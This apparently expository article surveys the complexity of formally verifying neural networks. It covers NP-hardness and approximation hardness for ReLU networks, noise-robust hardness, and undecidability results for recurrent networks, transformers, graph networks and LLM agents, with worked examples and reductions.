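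The output is the sum of all the spikes. Spikes for the same colour or the same pair of colours never overlap, so each colour and each pair contributes at most 1, and the output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2. A multicoloured clique reaches this maximum. Conversely, if the output is less than 1 below the maximum, every contribution must be positive. Each input is then within ⅛ of the label of some vertex, the chosen vertex for that input, and each sum of two inputs is within ¼ of the sum of the two chosen vertices' labels. Different pairs of vertices have different whole-number label sums, so the positive edge spike must belong to the edge between the two chosen vertices. The chosen vertices therefore form a clique.

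An algorithm that verified these networks in time f(d) · N^c would thus find multicoloured cliques in time f(k) times a fixed power of the graph's size. For networks with more hidden layers, Froese and colleagues start from Boolean formulas with several levels of "and" and "or", and ask whether the formula can be satisfied by setting exactly k variables to true. The network's k inputs specify those variables, and each additional layer evaluates one more level of the formula, which is why the class W[ℓ − 1] rises with depth.

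In the clique reduction, no ReLU has more than two inputs and all the weights are small, so combining several of the restrictions in this section still doesn't make verification easy. Froese and colleagues conclude that easy verification would require a specific assumption about networks that keeps the number of regions small. They do not know which assumption would be natural, or whether trained networks would satisfy it.

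| Restriction | Difficulty of verification |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of ReLUs | Polynomial time |
| Width 1 | Polynomial time |
| No negative weights, separate limits on each input, and an upper limit on one output | Polynomial time (one run of the network) |
| Fixed number of inputs and fixed depth | Polynomial time, but the exponent grows with both |
| All weights and biases −1, 0 or 1 | NP-complete |
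| At most two non-zero inputs per neuron | NP-complete |
| One hidden layer and one output | NP-complete |
| One input, width 4, unlimited depth | NP-complete |
| One input from 0 to 1, width 2 or 3, unlimited depth | Open |
| Fixed depth, in time about n^(cd) with c below the exponent for listing regions | Open |

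## Do approximate answers or random noise make verification easier?

Under standard assumptions, neither accepting approximate answers nor adding a little random noise gives a fast verification method with a guarantee for every ReLU network. Approximation is worth considering because it makes some NP-hard problems easy. In the maximum-cut problem, for example, putting each vertex into one of two groups at random cuts half of the edges on average, so the result is typically within a factor of about 2 of the best cut. Noise is worth considering because hard networks might depend on precisely chosen weights, which noise would disrupt.

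### The distance to the nearest violation

Suppose a network classifies an image as a dog, and let r₀ be the size of the smallest change to the image that alters this decision. Knowing r₀ would settle the local robustness query for every ε, so computing it exactly is NP-hard. A verifier may instead certify a smaller radius r within which no change alters the decision. The approximation ratio is r₀/r. If r₀ is 0.06 and the verifier certifies 0.02, the ratio is 3.

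Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, even though this ratio gets worse as networks grow. Here o(1) approaches 0 as n grows, so the result rules out a guarantee of 0.99 ln n, which is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. The theorem measures a change by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the changes to all the inputs.

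The proof starts from the set cover problem. Given some sets that together contain n elements, the task is to choose as few of them as possible so that every element is still in a chosen set. Take six elements and the sets

A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6}, C = {2, 3, 4, 5}.

A greedy method always picks the set with the most uncovered elements. It picks C first and then needs both A and B, although A and B alone would have been enough. In general, it uses at most about ln n times as many sets as necessary. A series of results, completed by Irit Dinur and David Steurer in 2014, shows that no polynomial-time method can do substantially better unless P = NP.

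Weng and colleagues build a network with one input u for each of the d sets, where 0 means leaving the set out and 1 means choosing it. With δ = 1/d, the network computes three things:

1. Each set gets the score ReLU(u − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − u). This is −δ at u = 0, rises to 0 at u = δ, stays there until u = 1 − δ, and then rises to δ at u = 1.
2. Each element gets the largest score of any set that contains it.
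3. The output is the smallest score of any element.

ReLUs can compute the smaller of two numbers as well as the larger, because min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). The original input has every u at 0, and a violation is an input with a positive output. In the example δ is 1/3:

| Inputs for A, B, C | Output | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −1/3 | 1 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1.5 |
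| 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1/30 | 1.4 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/3 | 2 |

The output is positive only if every element belongs to a set whose input is above 1 − δ, so these sets must form a cover. Setting every input to 1/2 therefore does not make the output positive. Each set in the cover adds slightly more than 1 − δ to the distance, so the distance to the nearest violation is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover. In the example, this is 2/3 · 2 = 4/3. Any approximation of the distance gives an equally good approximation of the size of the smallest cover, which proves the theorem.

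In this proof, n is the number of elements, and each maximum or minimum counts as one neuron. If we count every ReLU instead, the same argument still rules out a ratio of c · ln n for some constant c, but c may be well below 1.

The proof needs the ℓ1 norm because the distance has to grow with the number of sets in the cover. Local robustness usually limits the largest change to any single pixel, which is the ℓ∞ norm. Under that norm, choosing all the sets gives no greater distance than choosing one, so the distance doesn't depend on the size of the smallest cover. Under Euclidean distance, a cover with t sets has a distance of about √t, and the proof with the same network rules out only approximation ratios up to about √(ln n).

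### Approximating the largest output

A verifier can also try to approximate a network's largest output on the allowed inputs. Froese and colleagues showed that approximating it within any factor is NP-hard, and they later proved that the problem stays hard in the parameterized sense when the network has few inputs.

The cut network of the previous section shows why. Its output is the sum of w_ij · |x_i − x_j| over all edges of a graph with integer weights. For inputs between 0 and 1, the largest output is 0 if no cut has positive weight, and at least 1 otherwise. A method that always returned a number between a millionth of the true maximum and the maximum itself would return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second. It would therefore decide whether any cut has positive weight, which is an NP-complete problem.

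A small change to this network shows that distances are just as hard to approximate, even in the ℓ∞ norm. Let f be the cut network, x₁ one of its inputs and M a very large number, and consider

F(x) = f(x) − 1 + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − M).

At the original input, where every x_i is 0, F is −1. A violation is again an input with a positive output. If some cut has positive weight, setting the inputs of one group to 2 makes f at least 2 and F at least 1, which is a violation within distance 2. If no cut has positive weight, f is never positive, and F can be positive only if x₁ exceeds M. For example, setting every x_i to M + 1 makes f equal 0 and F equal 1. The nearest violation is therefore either within distance 2 or farther away than M. Since M can have thousands of digits, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio of ln n, or of a million, unless P = NP. Dividing all distances by M + 1 gives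 the same example with inputs between 0 and 1.

### Allowing a fixed error

Multiplicative factors depend on where zero is. If we add 1,000 to the output of the cut network, maxima of 0 and 1 become 1,000 and 1,001, which differ by only 0.1%. A fixed error tolerance ε avoids this problem. With such a tolerance, *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) asks whether the largest output is at least −ε, rather than at least 0. This is an exact query with a different threshold, so it is no easier. A more lenient version would accept yes or no if the maximum lies between −ε and 0.

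A construction from *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) shows that even the lenient version is NP-hard. Each Boolean variable gets an input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLUs. ReLU(x) is positive when x is positive (true), and ReLU(−x) is positive when x is negative (false). For each clause, we add the ReLUs for its three literals, and the output is the smallest of these sums.

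If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding inputs of 1 and −1 make every sum at least 1. Conversely, if the output is positive, every clause has a literal with a positive value, so the signs of the inputs give a satisfying assignment. So the largest output is at least 1 if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 if it is not. Subtracting 1 from the output gives a lenient query that is hard for every ε below 1.

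Ruan and colleagues use the negative of this output and conclude that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the output cannot reach 0. This is wrong because the output is always 0 when every input is 0. The formula is satisfiable exactly when their output can fall below 0. Sälzer and Lange object that numbers with the same sign can affect a sum differently, but this does not invalidate the corrected version, since the ReLUs turn all negative values into 0 and nothing cancels.

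The size of ε matters only relative to the network's outputs. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap from 1 to 1,000, so a tolerance of 500 is then as useless for making verification easier as a tolerance of ½ was before.

A tolerance does help when there are few inputs and the output changes slowly. Suppose moving an input by some amount never changes the output by more than K times that amount. Between neighbouring test points a distance s apart, the output can then exceed the average of their outputs by at most Ks/2. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) has K = 1 and outputs 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2. Two runs are therefore enough to prove that it never outputs more than 0 + 1 · 2/2 = 1 on the allowed inputs, which answers the query with forbidden outputs of at least 1.1.

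Ruan and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that repeatedly tests the point where the bound is weakest, and stops when the bound is within ε of the best output found. For several inputs, it nests one search inside another. On six networks with two inputs, it took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds, while Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, timed out on four of them. The running time depends mainly on the number of inputs rather than the number of neurons, but it grows quickly with more inputs. With 100 points per input, a search over eight inputs needs 10¹⁶ points. In their tests on images, Ruan and colleagues let only eight pixels vary at a time.

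The smallest valid K is the Lipschitz constant, which is NP-hard to approximate within any factor for networks with two or more hidden layers, according to Froese and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues' practical version estimates K by taking the steepest slope between points it has already tested and multiplying it by a factor above 1. If the search has missed a steeper part of the function, this estimate may be too small and the resulting bound wrong.

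### Adding noise to the weights

Several of the hardness proofs use weights that training would be unlikely to produce. The network of width 4, for instance, relies on slopes about 10⁻²⁸ wide, which even tiny amounts of noise would destroy. Verification might therefore be hard only for isolated networks surrounded by easy ones.

Smoothed analysis tests this kind of explanation. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise slightly changes each of its numbers, and we measure the running time averaged over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain why the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some of them.

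The explanation fails for ReLU networks. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias. The results are rounded to a fine grid to keep them rational, and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The theorem covers networks whose original weights lie between −1 and 1, with σ = 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). If a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every such network, NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per hidden neuron, and allowed inputs between 0 and 1.

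### Four ReLUs per clause

The proof translates a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network g. As before, a literal has the value x_i for X_i and 1 − x_i for "not X_i". A clause with literals a, b and c contributes

⅔ · [ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(b − ½) + ReLU(c − ½)] − ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − ⅓).

The first three ReLUs reward true literals, and the fourth removes the surplus if more than one is true:

| True literals | Reward | Surplus | Contribution |
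|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

On inputs of 0 and 1, g is therefore a third of the number of satisfied clauses. Other inputs can't do better. For any clause, let L be the average of its three literals, and let D be the sum of the distances from its three inputs to the nearer of 0 and 1. The formula for the clause's contribution then simplifies to

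min(L, ⅓) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. A clause that is true after rounding contributes exactly ⅓, and it cannot have contributed more before. If a clause is false after rounding, each of its literals was at most ½, so its value was equal to its distance from the nearer end. This means that L = D/3, and the contribution before rounding was at most 0. After rounding it is exactly 0. No clause loses anything by the rounding, so some input of zeros and ones gives the largest output:

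max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave false.

Every assignment makes exactly one of the earlier eight clauses on three variables false, and the largest output for this set is 7/3. Setting every input to ½ made the simplest translation from 3-SAT fail, but here each clause then contributes ⅓ − ½ = −1/6, and the output is only −4/3. Soltanalian compares this set with a satisfiable one, which replaces the clause "X0 or X1 or X2" with a second copy of another clause. Making all three variables false now satisfies all eight clauses, and the largest output is 8/3. A threshold of 5/2 separates the two largest outputs, with a margin of 1/6 on either side.

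### Why the gap survives the noise

Noise of 0.0005 in a single weight is small compared to a margin of 1/6, but a formula with m clauses gives a network with up to 14m + 4 weights and biases, and their small errors can add up. Soltanalian bounds the total change in the output by multiplying each error by the greatest influence it can have and adding the results. For σ = 2⁻¹¹, this bound is about 0.009m on average.

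An ordinary reduction from 3-SAT only distinguishes satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least one clause false, so the margin stays at 1/6 however large the formula is. With 1,000 clauses, the bound on the noise is about 9, so the noise could easily turn a safe network into an unsafe one, or the reverse.

The proof avoids this problem with a theorem that Johan Håstad published in 2001. Even if we know that a formula is either satisfiable or has no assignment that satisfies more than 90% of its clauses, it is NP-hard to tell which. (The figure cannot be much lower, because a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average if each has three different variables.) The largest output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 0.3m for the others. A threshold halfway between these two values leaves a margin of m/60 on both sides. With 1,000 clauses,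 the margin is almost 17, while the bound on the noise is about 9.

Both numbers grow in proportion to m, so the margin remains the larger of the two. Because the noise bound is a sum of many independent terms, it is very unlikely to be far above its average. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

A fast verifier for noisy networks would thus give a randomised algorithm for Håstad's problem:

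1. Translate the formula into a network. If it has fewer than 64 clauses, first make copies of it with new variables, which does not change the fraction of clauses that can be satisfied.
2. Add random noise to every weight and bias.
3. Run the verifier, but stop it after 100 times its expected running time.
4. If it returns "unsafe", answer that the formula is satisfiable.

With at least 64 clauses, the noise changes the answer with probability below 0.04%. The verifier exceeds its time limit with probability at most 1%, and approximating Gaussian noise on a computer adds at most another 1%. The total error probability is far below the 1/3 that BPP allows. In this argument, the verifier never makes a mistake, and the randomness comes only from the noise.

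Soltanalian illustrated the role of the margin by adding together copies of the eight-clause blocks. In one family, every copy was unsatisfiable, so the margin grew with the number of copies. In the other, only one copy was unsatisfiable. The noise level at which the bound still guaranteed the right answer in half of the trials hardly changed in the first family, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. In the second, it fell from 0.00115 to 0.0000085.

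The bound is pessimistic. When Soltanalian computed the exact maxima of noisy blocks, a noise level of 0.042 left the answer unchanged in 69.5% of trials with one block and 99.1% with 128 blocks. But at 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maxima in one direction, and adding more blocks no longer made the answer reliable.

### Guarantees for all networks and bounds for one

Like the earlier hardness results, these theorems only rule out guarantees that hold for every network. In smoothed analysis the noise is random, but the adversary still chooses the original network, which here encodes a hard formula. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict how long verification takes for networks trained on real data. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms for networks that have few unstable neurons or large margins from training.

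The theorems also don't prevent a fast method from finding a good bound for a particular network. Weng and colleagues presented two such methods in the same paper as their hardness proof. Both methods replace each unstable ReLU with simpler bounds. On small networks, they certified radii within a factor of 2 to 3 of the exact distance and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

For larger networks, the exact distance to the nearest violation is unknown, but the distance to any violation found is an upper limit on it. Dividing that limit by the certified radius gives the largest factor by which the radius could be too small, even without a general guarantee. For one classifier of handwritten digits with 1,024 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.031 per pixel, and an attack found violations at 0.129 on average, about four times as far away. For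 a six-layer classifier of small photographs with 2,048 neurons per layer, the averages were 0.0009 and 0.0187, a factor of about 21.

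## When does the verification of a network become undecidable?

A feedforward network has a fixed number of ReLUs, so a verifier can try every activation pattern. The number of patterns has no limit if a network may run for any number of steps or take inputs of any length. If such a network also uses exact arithmetic with no limit on digits, it can often simulate an arbitrary program or check a record of the program's run. Verifying it is then as hard as the halting problem.

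### A Turing machine inside a recurrent network

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and repeatedly computes a new state from the old one using the same weights. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine.

They replace the machine's tape with two stacks. The left stack holds the symbols to the left of the machine's current square, and the right stack holds the symbol on that square and everything to its right. In both, the nearest symbol is on top. To move right, the machine moves the top symbol of the right stack onto the left one.

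Each stack is a single number q, written in base 4 with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, as in the networks of width 4 above. An empty stack is 0. Let σ(s) = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The stack operations are then simple formulas:

- Read the top symbol: σ(4q − 2)
- Test whether the stack is empty: σ(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 otherwise
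- Add the symbol a: q/4 + (2a + 1)/4
- Remove the top symbol a: 4q − (2a + 1)

Suppose the left stack is 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16, and the right stack is 0.133, or 31/64. The machine reads a 0, replaces it with a 1 and moves right. The left stack becomes 13/64 + 3/4 = 61/64, which is 0.331 in base 4, and the right stack becomes 4 · 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, which is 0.33.

The operation depends on the symbol and on the machine's internal state, which other neurons store as zeros and ones. For a value v between 0 and 1, ReLU(v + c − 1) is v if c = 1 and 0 if c = 0. The network can therefore compute the result of every possible operation and keep only the right one. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) uses three neurons per stack, one each for its contents, its top symbol and the emptiness test.

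*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) describes a refined version of the construction in which each pass through the network makes exactly one machine step. One neuron stays at 0 until the machine reaches its accepting state, and then outputs 1. An algorithm that could determine whether this neuron ever outputs 1 would solve the halting problem. As with the program `main`, the query allows only one input, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited number of steps.

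### Three kinds of step bound

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm measure the effect of a step limit in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They take a ReLU network N of width 4, with four inputs and four outputs between 0 and 1, and feed each output back in as the next input. A query specifies a set of starting points, a forbidden set and possibly a bound T on the number of steps. A violation is a starting point from which the network reaches the forbidden set, within T steps if the query includes a bound.

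The difficulty depends on whether T is written in unary or binary. Unary represents T as a row of T marks, so a bound of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, compared with ten in binary.

| Bound T | One starting point | A box of starting points |
|---|---|---|
| In unary | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| In binary | EXPTIME-complete | NEXP-complete |
| No bound | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the bound T is written in unary, we can unroll the iterations into a feedforward network with T copies of N. Its size is polynomial in the length of the query, so the problem is in NP as before. With a single starting point, there is nothing to guess, so we only need to run the network for T steps.

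A bound of 10³⁰ takes only 100 binary digits, but the unrolled network has 10³⁰ copies of N. The network's activation pattern has at least as many entries, and a violating starting point may need a similar number of digits. Both the proof of a violation and the time to check it can therefore be exponential in the length of the query. NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs of this kind. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

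NEXP is provably larger than NP, so the binary version has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP. However, writing the bound in binary doesn't make any particular query harder. A query with a bound of 1,000 steps takes the same work in either notation, but we measure that work against the length of the input, which is shorter in binary.

Without a bound on the number of steps, a verifier can still search longer and longer runs for a violation, as with programs, but the search never ends if the network is safe. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that even approximating the smallest output over all starting points and any number of steps, to within any fixed error below ¼, is undecidable.

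Verification is undecidable even for one particular network, which simulates a universal Turing machine. The starting point encodes both the program and its input, so only the starting point changes from query to query. Verification cannot be undecidable for a fixed feedforward network, because the number of activation patterns is constant.

### Why the network has to flag invalid inputs

In the NP-complete and NEXP-complete cases, the violation must encode the tape on which the machine accepts, so the starting box must contain the encodings of all possible tapes. As in the proof for feedforward networks of width 4, the box also contains many numbers that encode nothing, and these must not count as violations.

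The network cannot first convert invalid numbers into valid encodings. It computes a continuous function, and there is a gap between any two encodings, so a conversion that produced only valid encodings would have to map the whole box to a single one.

Instead, the network uses its fourth number as a flag. The first number holds the left part of the tape, the second holds the machine's internal condition and the rest of the tape, and the third is for intermediate results. Before each simulated step, the network computes the following error for the next digit of each part of the tape, where x is the number that begins with that digit:

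err(x) = ReLU(1 − 4x) + ReLU(½ − |4x − 5/2|).

The error is 0 when 4x lies between 1 and 2 (the range for the digit 1) or between 3 and 4 (the range for the digit 3), and positive otherwise. The flag stores the largest error so far, including a similar error for an invalid internal condition, so it never decreases. The forbidden set requires the flag to be 0, so if the machine reads even one invalid digit, that rules out the starting point.

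For example, 1/3 is 0.111… in base 4, and its error stays 0 as long as the machine leaves these digits unchanged or replaces them with other valid ones. The number 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4 and has an error of ½, so the flag immediately rises to ½ and stays at or above that value, whatever the rest of the network does.

The network checks only the digits that the machine reads. This is enough, because a machine that accepts after finitely many steps has read only finitely many digits. Replacing the unread digits with valid ones gives a valid tape that the machine also accepts.

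The undecidability proof doesn't need the flag, because it uses a single starting point that is a valid encoding. Without the flag, three neurons per layer are enough.

All these simulations need exact arithmetic. Removing a digit multiplies the number and any error in it by 4, so an error of ε can grow to 4ᵏε after k steps. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for about 26 base-4 digits. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that a tape stored in a neuron quickly reaches the limits of the hardware. With a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states, so verification is decidable again.

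Bournez, Cohen and Wurm also believe, but have not proved, that bounded runs are easier to verify if the network never increases the distance between two inputs, because such a network cannot bring later digits to the front.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

Control systems often run a network repeatedly. The network takes an observation of a vehicle as input and outputs an action, the vehicle moves, and the network runs again on a new observation. If a ReLU network also describes how the vehicle moves in each time step, the whole loop is an iterated network. Verifying 50 steps of the loop is then a feedforward problem, but verifying all future steps is undecidable in general.

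Most vehicles do not move this simply. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) cites results showing that safety is undecidable when the controlled system has non-linear dynamics, whatever the controller. The paper defines safety over a limited period, so the time limit that helps with iterated ReLU networks is not enough to make safety decidable here.

The 2020 paper's example is ACAS Xu, the system for avoiding aircraft collisions whose prototype networks Katz and colleagues verified. They checked decidable queries about the advice a network gives in a certain range of situations. Whether two aircraft that follow the advice stay apart also depends on how they fly. The paper's method therefore computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, and possibly others. If this set contains no collision, the system is safe; otherwise, its safety remains unknown.

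### Recurrent networks that read words

The networks discussed so far receive all their input at the start. Bollig considers recurrent ReLU networks that receive a word one letter at a time and then give it a score. No algorithm can determine, for every such network, whether some word gets a score of at least ½, even though every word is finite and the network therefore always stops.

The proof uses probabilistic automata, which move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on the current letter. Bollig's example has two states, one of them accepting. On the letter α, it moves to the accepting state with probability 1/3 and to the other with probability 2/3. On β, it switches states. It therefore ends in the accepting state with probability 1/3 after reading the word α and 2/3 after reading αβ, so of these two words only αβ reaches the threshold of ½.

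A recurrent network can store the probability of each state in its neurons. Each new probability is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights that depend on the letter. The formula ReLU(v + c − 1) again selects the sum for the current letter, with c = 1 for that letter and c = 0 for the others.

For these automata, it is undecidable whether any word reaches a given probability. One proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. The problem is whether we can arrange given pairs of strings in a row, with repetitions allowed, so that the first strings joined together equal the second strings joined together. For example, the pairs (1, 10) and (01, 1), in that order, give 101 both times. An automaton whose letters are the pairs can turn each joined string into the digits of a probability, and the two probabilities are equal exactly when the strings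 are equal.

### Transformer encoders

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes all the letters of a word together. For each position in the word, an attention layer scores every position and then averages their values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. A transformer encoder processes a word once and accepts or rejects it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one word.

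This problem is NP-complete if the query gives a maximum word length in unary, NEXP-complete if it gives the length in binary, and undecidable if there is no maximum. Word length has the same effect here as time did for iterated networks, but for a different reason. The word contains a complete record of a Turing machine's computation, and the encoder checks that the record is correct. The encoder cannot run the machine itself for an unlimited number of steps because it has a fixed number of layers.

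The proof uses a tiling problem. We are given some types of square tile and rules for which may lie next to or above each other, and must decide whether we can lay tiles in rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, ending with a particular tile. Each row can describe a Turing machine's tape at one moment, since the machine reaches at most one new cell per step. The word lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder compares each tile with its neighbours.

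The neighbour in the previous row is at a distance that changes from row to row. To find it, the encoder needs strong assumptions:

- **Position encodings.** Each position i comes with the numbers i and 0 + 1 + … + i. The sums 0, 1, 3, 6 and so on are the positions at which the rows begin.
- **Hardmax attention.** Only the positions with the highest score count, and the layer averages their values equally. Practical transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight.
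- **Scores from a ReLU network.** The encoder applies a small ReLU network to the usual attention score.

The problem remains undecidable even when the encoder's calculations are limited to a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input word's length.

The special assumptions turned out to be unnecessary. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved the problem undecidable for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no position encodings. Their proof is by reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that Hilbert's problem is undecidable.

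For example, the word aaabb can represent the solution x = 3, y = 2 of the equation x² − 2y² = 1. If all scores are equal, an attention layer computes plain averages. The first layer can therefore compute, at every position, the fraction x/n of the n positions that contain the letter a. In the second layer, positions with an a contribute this fraction and the others contribute 0, so the new average is (x/n)². The same method gives (y/n)² for b. A marker that occurs exactly once, at the end of the word, gives 1/n² for the right-hand side. Equations with higher powers reduce to several quadratic equations with more unknowns, which require more letters.

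Verification can remain decidable even when the input length is unlimited. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers transformers in which each position attends to exactly one position, so no layer averages several values. Whether such a transformer accepts at least one word is decidable, but the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with exponential memory.

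### Graphs of any size

Graph networks process data such as molecules, where the vertices are atoms and the edges are bonds. Each layer combines every vertex's numbers with those of its neighbours. The weights are the same at every vertex, so one network can handle graphs of any size.

Sälzer and Lange proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2022) that, for networks that classify whole graphs, no algorithm can always determine whether some graph gives the output 0. They reduce Post's correspondence problem to this question through an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns are a graph and its vertex labels.

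The problem becomes decidable if each vertex has a limited number of neighbours, according to *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026). For example, in a two-layer network that classifies single vertices, the result for a vertex depends only on vertices at most two edges away. If no vertex has more than three neighbours, there are at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 of these, however large the graph is. A verifier can therefore list all possible neighbourhoods and turn each into an ordinary feedforward network.

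Limiting the activation function's output can also make verification decidable. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) translates graph networks into logical formulas and finds that some verification problems are decidable for networks whose ReLUs have an upper limit on their output.

### Language models that generate text step by step

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, processing all the text so far to choose the next token. The text it generates before its answer is called a chain of thought. A transformer can use it to write the record of a computation itself, whereas an encoder can only check a record in its input.

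Earlier proofs that such models can simulate every Turing machine relied on hardmax attention to find the machine's current tape square. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that softmax attention also suffices, by simulating counter machines, which have a few whole-number counters instead of a tape. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to the counters, and the machine can test whether a counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed that these machines can compute everything a Turing machine can.

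In the simulation, each new token records the instruction the machine has just carried out. The model doesn't have to store the counters because it can compute their values from the text. If the text contains seven instructions that add 1 to a counter and seven that subtract 1, a counter that started at 0 is 0 again. Softmax attention can make this comparison because it computes averages. If the order of the input letters matters, the model also needs information about relative positions, without which it cannot even recognise palindromes.

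Whether such a model will ever output a given token for a given prompt is therefore undecidable. This is Turing's original problem of whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.

Real language models may also be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that existing models such as Llama 4 can do this if they generate text step by step. The same holds for models with random weights, so this ability doesn't come from training.

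The answer is different if one model with fixed precision must process inputs of every length by itself. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such model can evaluate all arithmetic expressions, even with a chain of thought. In long inputs, the rounded position encodings repeat and small attention weights round to 0, so the model cannot distinguish some inputs with different answers.

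Models in use also have a maximum text length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give 256,000 tokens as an example. If the model always chooses the most likely token, verification up to this length is decidable, because a verifier can try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^1,280,000 prompts of the maximum length.

An external memory of unlimited size removes this limit. Qiao and colleagues describe an agent that calls fixed-precision transformers in a loop, uses simple tools and stores its results in such a memory. For every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that computes the same results. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever issue a given command.

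## What do smooth activations and fixed-precision arithmetic change?

Verifying a ReLU network is decidable because each ReLU has only two linear pieces and the arithmetic is exact. Many networks use smooth activations instead, and computers round numbers. Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for networks with common smooth activations and exact arithmetic. With rounding, verification is decidable for fixed-size inputs whatever the activation, but it remains hard.

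### Exponentials in a small network

The two classic smooth activations are

- sigmoid(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and
- tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which rises from −1 to 1.

Neither consists of finitely many straight pieces, so a verifier can't split the problem into linear programs. Isac and colleagues give the example

y = 4 · sigmoid(ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x3)),

with inputs between 0 and 1 and forbidden outputs between 1 and 2. Let s be the sigmoid's input and z its output. The ReLUs and the query become linear conditions as before, and the sigmoid becomes the equation

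z · (eˢ + 1) = eˢ.

This query is easy because we can invert the single sigmoid at the end. The output lies between 1 and 2 when z lies between ¼ and ½, so s must lie between −ln 3 (about −1.1) and 0. Three equal inputs give s = 0 and y = 2, which is a violation. In a deeper network, sigmoids feed into other sigmoids, so the equations contain nested exponentials. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, but they knew of no algorithm that always stops with the right answer for smooth networks in general.

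### Tarski's exponential function problem

In a 1951 paper, Tarski published a proof that real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable and asked whether this is still true when statements can also contain eˣ. An algorithm for these statements would also verify sigmoid and tanh networks, because we can translate every neuron as in the example.

Isac and colleagues proved the converse for networks that may also use a less common activation, τ(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and τ is therefore decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

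For the converse, they show that verification queries can express logarithms. If x is at least 1, then ln x = τ(x − 1). If x lies between 0 and 1, the network takes two more inputs, a and b, and the query requires sigmoid(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. These conditions force

- a = ln x − ln(1 − x),
- 2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x).

Since τ(x) = ln(1 + x), the expression a − 2b + τ(x) simplifies to ln x. When x = ½, for example, the three terms are 0, −1.099 and 0.405, which add up to −0.693, or ln ½.

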